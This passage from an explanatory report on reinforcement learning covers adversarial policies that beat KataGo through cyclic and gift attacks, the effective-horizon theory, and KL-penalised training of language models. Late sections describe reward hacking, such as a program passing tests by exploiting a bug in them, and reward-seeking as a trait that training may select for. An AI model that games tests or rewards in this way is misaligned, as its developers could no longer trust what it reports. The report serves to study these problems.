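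The compute needed to match perfect play grew about sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and one column. On the 9-by-9 board, it took just under three hours on one graphics card. If the trend continued, a 19-by-19 board would need about 280 million ($7^{10}$) times as much compute, or nearly 100,000 years on the same card. Go is a different game and the extrapolation goes far beyond the data, but the trend gives no reason to think KataGo's training has already reached perfect play.

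### Positions that KataGo keeps re-evaluating

KataGo's analysis of small boards also suggests that it is some way from perfect. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator describes using it for several months to explore 7-by-7 and 8-by-8 Go. On 7-by-7, it confirmed much of the earlier human analysis but also found a surprising move that seems to gain Black a point under Japanese rules. Wu regards these results as very good guesses rather than proofs.

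On 9-by-9, KataGo kept changing its evaluations and finding refutations of its own play. Wu then trained a special network only on 9-by-9 positions for a few months, including many that the main networks had misjudged. This helped a lot, but the opening book Wu built with the new network still contains many side variations with a winning chance of around 70%. An exact evaluation would be a win, a loss or a draw. With so many positions still unresolved on a board of 81 points, KataGo is very unlikely to play perfectly on the full board of 361.

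The strongest programs also have known gaps on the full board. One is problem 120 from a classical Japanese collection, reputed to be the hardest Go problem in the world. A network trained specially on this problem found important new moves in 2019, and a volunteer spent nearly a year training a stronger one, according to KataGo's *Extra Networks*. Morse said enthusiasts also collect complicated life-and-death positions that KataGo misreads, so that the developers can train it on them.

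### How large a handicap could a perfect player give?

Handicap stones measure differences in strength, so KataGo's distance from perfect play can be expressed as the number of stones a perfect player could give it. Any estimate of that number is an opinion, because nobody has a perfect player to test it with.

According to an old saying that predates Go programs, a top professional would need three stones against God. Shin's experience in training suggests that three is too few. He had a chance against AI only with three stones, so if the saying were right, today's programs would already be about as strong as God, yet they lose to newer versions and to copies of themselves that search more. However, Shin's match result suggests a gap closer to two stones, at least with KataGo's settings in that match, which would make the saying more plausible.

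Morse thought that Shin read out sequences of moves better than KataGo in all three games, but that KataGo was far better at judging which of the resulting positions was best. If so, a perfect player would beat KataGo partly through better reading, though Morse didn't put a number on this.

One program can be rated far above another in Elo while scoring only slightly more points per game. Suppose one program finishes an average of one point ahead of another at a fair komi. If the margin typically varies by ten points from game to game, as it might between humans, the better program wins about 54% of the time, a difference of 28 Elo. If it varies by only one point, the better program wins about 84%, or roughly 290 Elo. As programs become more consistent, the same improvement in points adds more Elo. KataGo could therefore gain many hundreds of Elo and still be only a few points better.

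The question also has no single answer, because the definition of perfect play doesn't specify how to play from a lost position. A perfect player giving a handicap could try to lose by as few points as possible, or it could choose the moves its opponent is most likely to answer wrongly. The second approach might overcome a much larger handicap against KataGo, since far weaker programs trained specifically to exploit its mistakes have beaten it in games without a handicap.

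## How can a weak player beat a superhuman Go program?

A weak player can beat a superhuman Go program by steering the game into positions that the program badly misjudges. The best-known example involves a large ring of stones. KataGo can lose such a ring, and the game with it, when a player with a few months' experience might have saved the stones.

Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues found this weakness in 2022 by training a second program solely to beat KataGo. They describe it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*.

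### Training an opponent for one program

Wang's team used the same basic idea as Littman's soccer experiment, where a new challenger trained against each frozen policy. They froze KataGo, the victim, and trained an adversary on games against it. The adversary started from random weights and learned only from its own moves, because it was meant to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. Its network had about a million adjustable numbers, compared with KataGo's 47 million.

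The adversary had no access to KataGo's weights, but it could submit any position to KataGo's network and read the output. An ordinary AlphaZero-style search uses the program's own network to choose the opponent's replies, whereas the adversary's tree search drew them from KataGo's policy network. This is a good model of KataGo playing without search, and a rougher one of KataGo with search. Simulating KataGo's search as well would have multiplied the computation by KataGo's number of visits.

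A program with random weights loses to KataGo almost every time, so it learns very little from those games. Wang's team therefore started training their adversary against an early, weak version of KataGo that didn't search. Whenever the adversary won more than half of its games (later three quarters), they switched to a stronger version or gave KataGo more search. In the last stage, the adversary played against the strongest network of the time with 131,072 visits.

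This took about a million games and 14% as much computing as KataGo's own training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) gives a higher figure for KataGo's training, which lowers the share to about 10%.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
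| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang's team estimated that this version of KataGo was stronger than any human with about 128 visits or more per move. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary used 600 visits, and giving it more didn't help.

### The cyclic attack, move by move

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on Wang's team, annotated a typical game in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits and the adversary played White.

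The adversary opened with poor moves, and before move 10 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90%, an assessment a strong human would have shared. At move 20, the adversary began building a small square group in one quarter of the board. The group was dead by normal standards. Elsewhere, the adversary played close to the edges and let KataGo take the centre.

KataGo's stones gradually formed a ring around the adversary's small group, trapping it. From move 74, the adversary began to surround the ring from the outside as well, which took more than a hundred moves. KataGo often played elsewhere during this time, probably because it was already so strong around the ring.

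A ring in this situation is in danger because it is cut off from KataGo's other groups and the adversary's stones inside it prevent it from making two eyes. KataGo can easily save it by capturing the small group in the middle, which has few liberties and no way to escape, before the adversary fills the ring's own liberties. KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189. After that the ring was lost, and KataGo had no way to make up the points in the remaining 109 moves.

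In games like this, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stays above 99% for most of the game and collapses shortly before the capture, often one move before. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, lists games against KataGo without search that the adversary won by 106.5 to 137.5 points.

The adversary's own play is unreliable. Pelrine reviewed ten of its losses, and in four of them the adversary could have captured the ring but let KataGo save it.

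David Wu, KataGo's creator, has suggested that the network may count a ring's liberties more than once. The network passes information about a group from each stone to its neighbours, and in a ring that information eventually comes back to where it started. The network would then judge the ring much safer than it is. Rings are also rare in normal games, so self-play had given the network few chances to correct the mistake.

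Wang's team tested whether the shape itself was responsible by comparing pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones. The difference broke the ring but didn't change the best move or the safety of any group. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently. This is good evidence that the network misjudges the ring shape itself, though it doesn't confirm Wu's explanation of how it does so.

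### Why more search is not enough

The convergence theorem for tree search implies that, with unlimited search, KataGo would find the rescue. To find out how much search it needs in practice, Wang's team took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and went back to the last position in each where it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of the ten.

But the adversary in those games had trained only against KataGo with up to 256 visits. After it trained against more search, its traps became inescapable earlier. In games it won against KataGo with ten million visits, the last chance to escape came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in the earlier set. Wang's team also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits and gave it a billion visits to find the right move, but it chose a losing move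 in all five.

The search has this difficulty because it uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. The network rates the ring as safe until a line of play gets close to the capture, so the search tends to spend little time on moves that would save it.

### Other programs and human players

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These are low win rates, but even the best humans almost never beat such programs. In these games the adversary predicted its opponent's moves with KataGo's network, so its predictions were often wrong.

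After studying the adversary's games, Pelrine used the attack without computer help and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the KGS Go server, a version of KataGo that someone else was running. Pelrine also beat it after giving it nine handicap stones, an advantage with which a professional would almost certainly beat anyone. KataGo and Leela Zero each lost to Pelrine even when using 100,000 visits, and other players have since beaten FineArt, ELF OpenGo and Sai with the same attack.

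The adversary is a very weak player. A novice on Wang's team beat it by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. The team then let the public play it on KGS for a month, and after more than 2,300 games it was ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's rank. So the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and nearly any regular Go player beats the adversary. The adversary still used KataGo's network to predict its human opponents, but Wang's team doubt that a more accurate model would have helped it much.

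This result goes against a common assumption about self-play. Rock-paper-scissors relationships can easily arise between weak players, but some researchers had argued that they become rarer as players improve, and that strong Go programs would therefore be hard to beat except by playing better Go.

### The passing attack and other objections

The first version of the paper reported a different attack, which depended on the scoring rules. The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo was far ahead. KataGo then passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. By human scoring, KataGo would have won easily. But under the Tromp–Taylor rules the scattered stones counted even though they were dead, so KataGo got no points for the areas around them and lost.

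KataGo made a real mistake in the game it was playing, even though the loss looks like a technicality. It had trained under these rules and received them as part of its input, and Wang's team had turned off KataGo's optional features for playing by human conventions. After its last move, KataGo put its chance of winning above 99.5%, when the adversary could win by passing.

The mistake also had little practical importance. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, but couldn't win when KataGo searched with 32 visits. A simple patch that stops KataGo from passing while the result could still change defeated the attack in all 1,000 test games. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a blog post about the research, calls such exploits uninteresting.

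Wang's team discovered the cyclic attack by training a new adversary against the patched version. This attack doesn't depend on the scoring rules, because the adversary actually captures the ring.

Another objection is that KataGo couldn't learn from its losses. A professional who lost a ring of stones would be on guard in the next game, while KataGo's network stayed the same for thousands of games. This makes comparisons with humans unfair, since nobody can play a million practice games against a frozen copy of a human champion. But it doesn't support the claim that trained programs are unbeatable, because an optimal policy wouldn't need to adapt. Most people who use Go programs also play against fixed networks.

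The adversary's access to KataGo's network was also unusual by the standards of human matches. But anyone can get the same access by downloading KataGo, and Pelrine needed none during the games. Access mattered more for discovering the attack. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals and amateurs used it, yet as far as Wang's team knew, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

### Is "superhuman" still the right word?

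The title of the blog post suggests that even the strongest Go programs aren't superhuman, because strong human players can beat them. If "superhuman" means that no human can win, Pelrine's wins show that this is correct.

KataGo is still superhuman in this report's sense, which is that it beats the best humans in ordinary matches. Shin Jin-seo's two wins in 2026 came with a two-stone handicap, and nobody would expect a top professional to win an even match by playing normal Go. "Superhuman" accurately describes KataGo's usual level of play, but not how bad its worst mistakes are.

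Tseng and colleagues propose a standard called human robustness. They imagine an observer who knows everything about a game and can hand some of the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The program is human-robust if there is no point where that person, without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately do much better. KataGo fails this test because an amateur who took over at the right moment would capture the stones inside the ring.

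### Training KataGo on the attack

Wu began training KataGo on cyclic positions in December 2022. About 0.08% of its self-play games started from positions Wu had picked by hand, mostly from the adversary's games. Some of these positions came in pairs that had the same group with different numbers of liberties.

This worked well against the original adversary. By May 2023, the adversary won only 5.9% of its games against KataGo without search, and none of 400 at 1,600 visits. But when Wang's team trained it further against the new networks, for about half as long as before, it won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 at 100,000. It still captured a ring, but in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

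Tseng and colleagues, a team that included Wang, Gleave and Pelrine, then tested three defences: more of Wu's training, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of network. They trained new adversaries against each defended program. For each program, the table shows the cyclic adversary trained against it that did best when the program searched a lot:

| Defended program | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
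|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | Not reported | 78% |

Between the December and May 2024 versions, Wu had added positions from the attacks on the December network. The cyclic adversary that had won 65% of its games against the December network won only 3% against the May 2024 network. Tseng's team then trained the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network for another 293 processor-days, less than 1% of the computing used to train the May 2024 network. It learned to build a larger, longer ring and won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network playing at 65,536 visits, about a thousand times as much search as that network needs to be superhuman. Its win rate was still rising when the team stopped training it.

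Pelrine could use this version of the attack as well, and beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on the third attempt.

Training on known attacks evidently doesn't teach KataGo a general rule about rings. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, KataGo's developer warned against reading much into the particular variant an adversary finds. There are many variants, since the ring can be large or small, with or without an eye, and the group inside can be alive, dead or undecided. A defence has to handle all of them, because an adversary needs only one that works.

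### The gift attack

Tseng's team also found an attack on the December 2023 network that doesn't use a ring. They started from an early version of the original adversary, before it had discovered the cyclic attack, to encourage a different strategy. The resulting adversary won 91% of its games at 512 visits.

The attack relies on the superko rule. KataGo has a single stone next to an empty point and needlessly plays there, making a chain of two stones that the adversary captures by placing one stone. KataGo would normally recapture that stone immediately, but superko forbids this because it would return the whole board to its position before KataGo added the second stone. The adversary uses the delay to rescue a group that had been dead, and KataGo loses.

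KataGo had trained with superko, and its network receives an input that marks the moves superko forbids. Giving up the two stones would have gained nothing under other rules either, and a human would keep them.

More search protects KataGo much better against the gift attack than against the cyclic attack, and the adversary's win rate drops sharply above 1,024 visits. The damage always comes a small, fixed number of moves after the gift, so a deeper search can find it. In the cyclic attack, the adversary can set the trap further in advance. Pelrine used the gift attack successfully against KataGo playing without search but failed in several attempts at 256 and 512 visits. After Wu added positions from this attack to KataGo's training, the adversary lost all 200 test games against the May 2024 network.

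### Nine rounds of attack and defence

If training against one attack stops that attack, repeating the process might eventually stop them all. Tseng's team started with the 2022 version of KataGo and the original adversary. In each round, they trained KataGo until its results against the current adversary stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the new KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, so its training games included far more rings than Wu's did.

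KataGo learned to handle each new adversary quickly. With at least 16 visits, it usually beat the latest adversary and all the earlier ones, though it rarely reached a 100% win rate even against opponents that played very poor Go. The ninth adversary, which trained against the final version of KataGo, still won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits by using a small ring around a diamond of four stones. A person who could defend against one of these attacks could almost certainly defend against the others, but each variant was new to KataGo.

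The rounds also took a lot of computing. Training the nine adversaries took about 18 times as much as training the nine defences, so stopping a known attack takes far less computing than finding the next one.

Tseng's team then tested whether an attacker that hadn't taken part in the earlier rounds could also succeed. They again started from the early version of the original adversary. After training with 5% of the computing used to train the victim, the new attacker won 81% of its games at 512 visits.

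This adversary gets KataGo to build a ring that includes bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones facing each other across a gap of two empty points. It is normally a strong connection, because if the opponent plays on one of the empty points, the player can take the other. *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, describes one game in which the first joint appears on move 24 and a large ring by move 102. The adversary then threatens to split one of the joints. KataGo connects it, which fills one of the ring's last liberties, so the adversary captures the whole ring on the next move. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing one of the many loose stones the adversary had left around it.

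With 4,096 visits, KataGo usually detected the danger, and the adversary won only 4% of the games. The nine rounds had therefore made KataGo harder to beat when it searched a lot. They had also made it slightly weaker at ordinary Go, by about 107 Elo at 4,096 visits.

### Is self-play the cause?

Every program known to be vulnerable had used, or probably used, a convolutional network. Each layer of such a network mainly combines information from neighbouring points, so information crosses the board in small steps. That fits Wu's explanation of why rings cause trouble. Tseng's team therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board within a single layer.

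The transformer program learned through self-play, like KataGo. Its estimated strength at 32,768 visits matched that of the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary had never trained against a transformer, yet it won 2.5% of its games at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. That extra training took a lot of computation relative to the transformer's own training, at 409 processor-days compared with 563.

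The transformer also misjudged rings on a small board. In one 11-by-11 position that was winning for Black, it gave White a 79.9% chance of winning on average at 512 visits. When the researchers moved one stone to break the ring, that estimate fell to 1.7%, which was about right.

Convolution therefore isn't necessary for the weakness. Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining cause is self-play, which all these programs use. In self-play, the opponent is always equally strong and chooses moves in the same way, so neither side gains much from trying unusual plans. The network can then learn a way of judging groups that works in the positions both copies produce but fails badly on rings.

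This argument by elimination leaves other possibilities open. The transformer had only 16 layers, and Tseng's team accept that a much deeper one might do better. They also didn't train the same network without self-play, which would have been a more direct test.

Some evidence suggests that the network also matters. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that a network combining convolutional and transformer layers was significantly harder for the cyclic adversary to beat, though Tseng and colleagues note that it was still vulnerable. KataGo also played nearly a fifth of its games in the nine rounds against opponents that built rings, yet it still failed on new variants. Those games should have helped more if the only problem were a lack of rings in self-play. Self-play probably explains why KataGo learned a faulty method, but the method seems hard to correct partly because of how neural networks generalise.

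It is unclear how well KataGo's current networks would resist attack, because nobody seems to have published a comparable attack on a version newer than May 2024. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) cites a win rate above 97% against KataGo, but that figure is for the 2022 network. The transformer networks that KataGo's developers released in 2026 were presumably trained on cyclic positions, unlike the transformer network that Tseng's team built. Given the results so far, it would be surprising if a new adversary found no weakness.

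### What an adversary's results prove

A successful adversary gives a lower bound on exploitability. If the original adversary played half of its games with each colour, its 97.3% win rate at 4,096 visits means KataGo's exploitability is at least about 0.95 out of a maximum of 1. At ten million visits the estimated bound is 0.44, but this comes from only 50 games, and its true value could plausibly be as low as 0.15.

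A win rate below 50%, such as the ninth adversary's 42% at 65,536 visits, gives no useful bound of this kind, though 42% is still remarkable for such a poor player.

An adversary doesn't always give the best available lower bound on exploitability. At 4,096 visits, the version of KataGo that had been through nine rounds lost 59% of its games to the ninth adversary and 66% to the ordinary 2022 KataGo. The second result gives a higher bound, 0.32 instead of 0.18, but only because the 2022 KataGo plays better Go. Losses to a stronger player and losses to a novice with a trick both count toward exploitability, so Wang's team also checked that their adversary lost to weak humans.

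For a similar reason, they tracked how much computing their attacks used. Anyone who uses as much computing as KataGo's developers did should be able to train an equally strong program and win about half of the games, so an attack is informative when it uses much less. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network used 9% as much computing as its victim, including all the training of the earlier adversaries it was built on.

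Failing to train a winning adversary doesn't prove that the victim is safe. Wang's team saw little progress for hundreds of processor-days before their adversary abruptly found a strategy that worked against a victim using a lot of search. When Tseng's team started an adversary from a copy of the KataGo network it was meant to beat, the adversary's win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps. An adversary's starting point seems to matter a great deal, and nobody can yet predict which runs will succeed.

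Methods that need less computation would let researchers look for weaknesses in more places. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes one called MADRID, which searches directly for a varied set of situations in which a program does badly, without training an adversary.

Failed attacks can make a Go program look safer than it is, as the nine-round version of KataGo shows. At 4,096 visits, the adversary that used bamboo joints won 4% of its games, and another, which began by passing several times, won 5%. Both had stopped improving. Anyone who had seen only those two attempts might have concluded that the defence worked at that level of search, but the ninth adversary won 59% of its games there.

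## Why does reinforcement learning work so well without the guarantees?

The problems people give to reinforcement learning are usually much easier than the hardest ones a theorem has to cover. A worst-case bound must hold even for a maze where one exact sequence of moves leads to a reward and nothing along the way gives a hint, but few real tasks are like that. Deep Q-learning's estimates could grow without limit but rarely do, and Go programs keep getting stronger with more training, although no theorem guarantees it. It is more difficult to explain what makes a problem easy, and the bounds in the previous sections are little help.

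### Environments with known answers

In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) collected 155 environments small enough to solve exactly: 67 Atari games, 55 levels from a set of computer-generated video games and 33 gridworld puzzles, each with a limit of 10 to 200 steps. A program listed every state that could occur, up to tens of millions per environment. None of the environments involves chance, so the same actions always lead to the same result.

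They then ran two standard algorithms for five million steps on each environment. Deep Q-learning found an optimal policy in 117 of them. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy gradient method that limits how far the policy changes at each update, found one in 95. So neural networks sometimes reach an optimal policy without a guarantee. But these environments have a fixed start and no opponent, so a program needs only one good sequence of actions, whereas a Go program needs an answer to whatever its opponent does.

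In the worst case, an algorithm choosing among $A$ actions for $T$ steps may have to try about half of all $A^T$ action sequences. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, that is more than $10^{25}$ steps of experience, but both algorithms needed fewer than 1.5 million.

One reason, Laidlaw and colleagues found, is that a program can often play optimally by working out how well each action would do if every later action were random, and choosing the best one. This works in 104 of the 155 environments: 80 of the 95 that PPO solved, but only 24 of the 60 that it didn't. Random play scores badly in most games, but the method only needs the best action to score higher than the others.

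### The effective horizon

To turn this into a measure of difficulty, Laidlaw and colleagues analysed a simple algorithm. At each step, it tries every possible sequence of the next $k$ actions and follows each one with random play to the end, $m$ times. It commits to the first action of the sequence with the highest average total, then repeats the process from the next step. If $m_k$ is the smallest $m$ that gives at least a 50% chance of finding an optimal policy, the effective horizon is

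$$H = \min_k \big(k + \log_A m_k\big)$$

The algorithm needs $T^2 A^H$ steps of experience, so $H$ replaces the full length $T$ in the exponent.

In a simple ten-step task, each step offers one right action and one wrong one. Each right action gives a reward of 1 until the first mistake, after which there is no more reward. Random play after a right first action always ends with a total of at least 1, while random play after a wrong one ends with 0. One random continuation per action is therefore enough to identify the right one, so $k$ and $m$ are both 1 and the effective horizon is 1. It would still be 1 with a hundred steps, or if the whole reward arrived at the end, because the algorithm compares only totals.

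Now suppose the task gives a reward of 1 for ten right actions in a row and nothing otherwise. After a right first action, random play has a 1 in 512 chance of succeeding. The algorithm needs about 240 random continuations per action for an even chance of getting all ten steps right. The effective horizon is therefore about 9, and each extra step in the task adds about 1 to it.

The algorithm has to look further ahead when random play is misleading. Suppose there are four actions. One gives a reward of 0.6 and ends the task, another gives 1 if the program follows it with the one correct action out of four, and the other two give nothing. Random play after the better action averages only 0.25, so sampling more random continuations makes the program more likely to choose the wrong action. Trying every pair of actions reveals the reward of 1, so the effective horizon is 2.

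Laidlaw and colleagues compared this measure with earlier bounds. The table shows how well each one predicted PPO's results. The correlation and the typical error are for the environments that PPO solved.

| Basis of the bound | Rank correlation with steps needed | Typical error, as a factor | Success or failure predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 | 72 billion | 63% |
| Time for random play to try every action in every state | 0.35 | 6.3 million | 72% |
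| Number of steps one must plan ahead, ignoring later rewards | 0.69 | 110,000 | 75% |
| States × actions × steps | 0.26 | 20 | 67% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 31 | 86% |

PPO solved 61% of the environments, so always predicting success would have been right almost as often as the worst-case bound. Deep Q-learning's results had a correlation of 0.77 with PPO's, and the effective horizon ranked the environments about as well. It was worse at predicting how much learning would speed up when rewards for partial progress were added, with correlations of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for deep Q-learning.

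This is good evidence about why deep reinforcement learning succeeds on short deterministic tasks. It doesn't provide a practical guarantee, because calculating the effective horizon requires a full table of the environment, and anyone with that table can solve the environment directly. The effective horizon also leaves out generalisation from one state to similar ones, which Go programs depend on.

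Results on such benchmarks also may not carry over to other problems. Vinitsky (2026) argues in *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms* that researchers care about Atari only as a stand-in for other, usually unspecified problems, and have no agreed way to get from benchmark scores to claims about those problems. Vinitsky blames this for the field's continued reliance on variants of PPO, an algorithm about ten years old. PPO still falls well short of optimal play in larger games. Cornelisse (2026) reports in *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* that a PPO program reached 71% of the maximum possible reward in Craftax, a game of crafting and fighting, after 20 billion steps.

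### Starting from a good policy

The effective horizon can also be calculated for a starting policy other than random play, and a good one can make it much shorter. In the ten-step task that rewards only a perfect sequence, a policy that picks the right action 90% of the time succeeds in 39% of attempts when its first action is right, compared with 0.2% for random play. Laidlaw and colleagues started PPO from pre-trained policies in 82 environments and found that the effective horizon predicted the change in learning speed well.

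Language models benefit from the same effect. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as an important part of training the most advanced models. In the basic setting, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. The next state is that text plus the token, so the transitions are deterministic. The reward often comes only at the end, for example 1 if the final answer to a maths problem is correct and 0 otherwise.

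Reinforcement learning for language models starts from a base model, which has already learned from a huge amount of text and solves many problems at least occasionally. Starting from random play would be hopeless, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{5000}$ possible answers of 1,000 tokens.

### The best policy under a penalty

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the base model. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the base model's probability of giving answer $y$, and $r(y)$ is the reward, the aim is to find the policy $\pi$ that maximises

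$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi_0$, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for $r(y)$ and substitute it into the objective, which becomes $\beta \ln Z$ minus β times the divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same.

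Suppose a model has three possible answers to a question. One is wrong, one is correct and uses a common method, and one is correct and uses a rare method.

| Answer | Reward | Base model | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.25 | Best policy, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0 | 80% | 59.5% | 6.8% | 0.02% |
| Correct, common method | 1 | 19% | 38.4% | 88.5% | 95.0% |
| Correct, rare method | 1 | 1% | 2.0% | 4.7% | 5.0% |

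With β = 0.25, the best policy under the penalty still gives the wrong answer 6.8% of the time, so it isn't optimal for the reward alone. The common method also stays exactly 19 times as likely as the rare one at every β, because both earn the same reward.

### Why training may not get there

The formula assumes an exact calculation over every possible answer, whereas real training samples a few answers at a time. A widely used algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples a group of answers to the same question and scores each one by

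$$\frac{r - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, the correct ones score +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58, and the update makes the correct ones more likely. If all eight are wrong, they all score zero. As Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out, the reward then gives the model nothing to learn from, and this happens most often on the problems where it most needs to improve.

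Suppose the base model finds the correct answer to a question once in a million attempts. With β = 0.1, the best policy under the penalty would give that answer about 2% of the time. But a program that samples answers from the base model in groups of eight would draw the correct one in only about one group in 125,000.

Self-play in Go largely avoids this problem. Two copies of a program are evenly matched, so even when both play terribly, one of them wins and the program can learn from the result.

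Sampling can also shift the balance between correct answers. In the example above, 92% of groups of eight contain no answer that uses the rare method. Training then often reinforces only the common method, which makes the rare one rarer. Without a penalty, nothing in training corrects this shift, because every mixture of the two correct methods earns the same reward.

### Optimal for the wrong thing

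A policy can maximise the reward exactly and still fail at the task its developers had in mind. Hu and colleagues define reward hacking as behaviour that scores highly without solving the task in the intended way. Suppose the rare answer in the table were a program that passes the tests by exploiting a bug in them. Its reward would still be 1, and the formula would raise its probability by the same factor as a genuine solution's. A convergence theorem does not prevent this, because it applies to the reward used in training even when the developers should have written a different one.

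A policy can also solve the training task for a reason that doesn't hold elsewhere. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall a program that was rewarded for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Running right was a good policy for those levels, much as taking two stones from a heap of four was optimal against the beginner in the earlier example.

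### New solutions or more reliable old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training teaches language models to solve new problems or only makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems solved in at least one of $k$ attempts.

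Allowing more attempts per problem can change which model scores higher. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems, and after training it always solves 60 of them and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 rises from 5% to 60%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the base model solves nearly all 100, while the trained model still solves 60.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in maths, programming and problems involving images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell steadily.

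Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on very hard competition problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for five of the six they could judge. Programming tests, which are almost impossible to pass by guessing, showed the same pattern.

When Yue and colleagues added a small penalty (β = 0.001) for leaving the base model, pass@1 was about the same but pass@128 was much lower, although the penalty might have been expected to preserve rare solutions. The formula for the best policy can't explain this result, which suggests that training ended far from that policy.

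A more direct comparison supports this. A policy that maximised the reward would solve, on its first attempt, every problem the base model can solve at all. Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms on new problems similar to the training ones, and each trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. That gap is very large, though part of it could come from lucky guesses by the base model or from the trained models failing to generalise to new problems.

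Cai and colleagues replied in 2026 with a method that does raise success over many attempts. They first sample 256 answers per problem to find problems just within or just beyond a model's reach. They then train the model on a teacher model's worked solutions to 20 of these problems, and afterwards run ordinary GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty. They repeat the whole process three times. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

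This confirms the original finding for ordinary training on small models, and also shows a way to overcome the limit it describes. But the improvement isn't evidence that reinforcement learning finds new solutions unaided, since a teacher supplied some of them. Yue and colleagues had already found that training on a stronger model's solutions extends what a model can solve. Cai and colleagues also cite studies with more favourable results for reinforcement learning alone, including one in which longer, carefully controlled training enabled a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

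The disagreement is partly about what counts as new. A language model assigns almost any text some tiny probability, so it could produce a correct proof with enough attempts, as even random typing would. If practice on easier problems raises the chance of solving a harder one from one in a billion to one in a hundred, the model has in practice gained an ability, even though the solution was possible before. Yue and colleagues tested models of up to 32 billion parameters and left open whether much more training would change the result. Their experiments show how typical training affected those models, but don't establish a limit on what reinforcement learning can do for larger ones.

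### Which strategies training favours

When several policies earn the same reward, convergence theorems don't determine which one a program will learn. Researchers have recently studied this using the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in how common a trait is to the covariance between having the trait and being successful.

In the three-answer example, suppose answers using the common correct method have an overconfident tone and the other two answers don't. With β = 0.25, the share of overconfident answers rises from 19% to 88.5%, even though the reward doesn't depend on tone. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested this idea by training a small table-based policy with GRPO. Traits positively correlated with reward became more common, negatively correlated ones became rarer, and the Price equation tracked the changes very closely.

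Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a more general framework for measuring the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn a reward and then does it.

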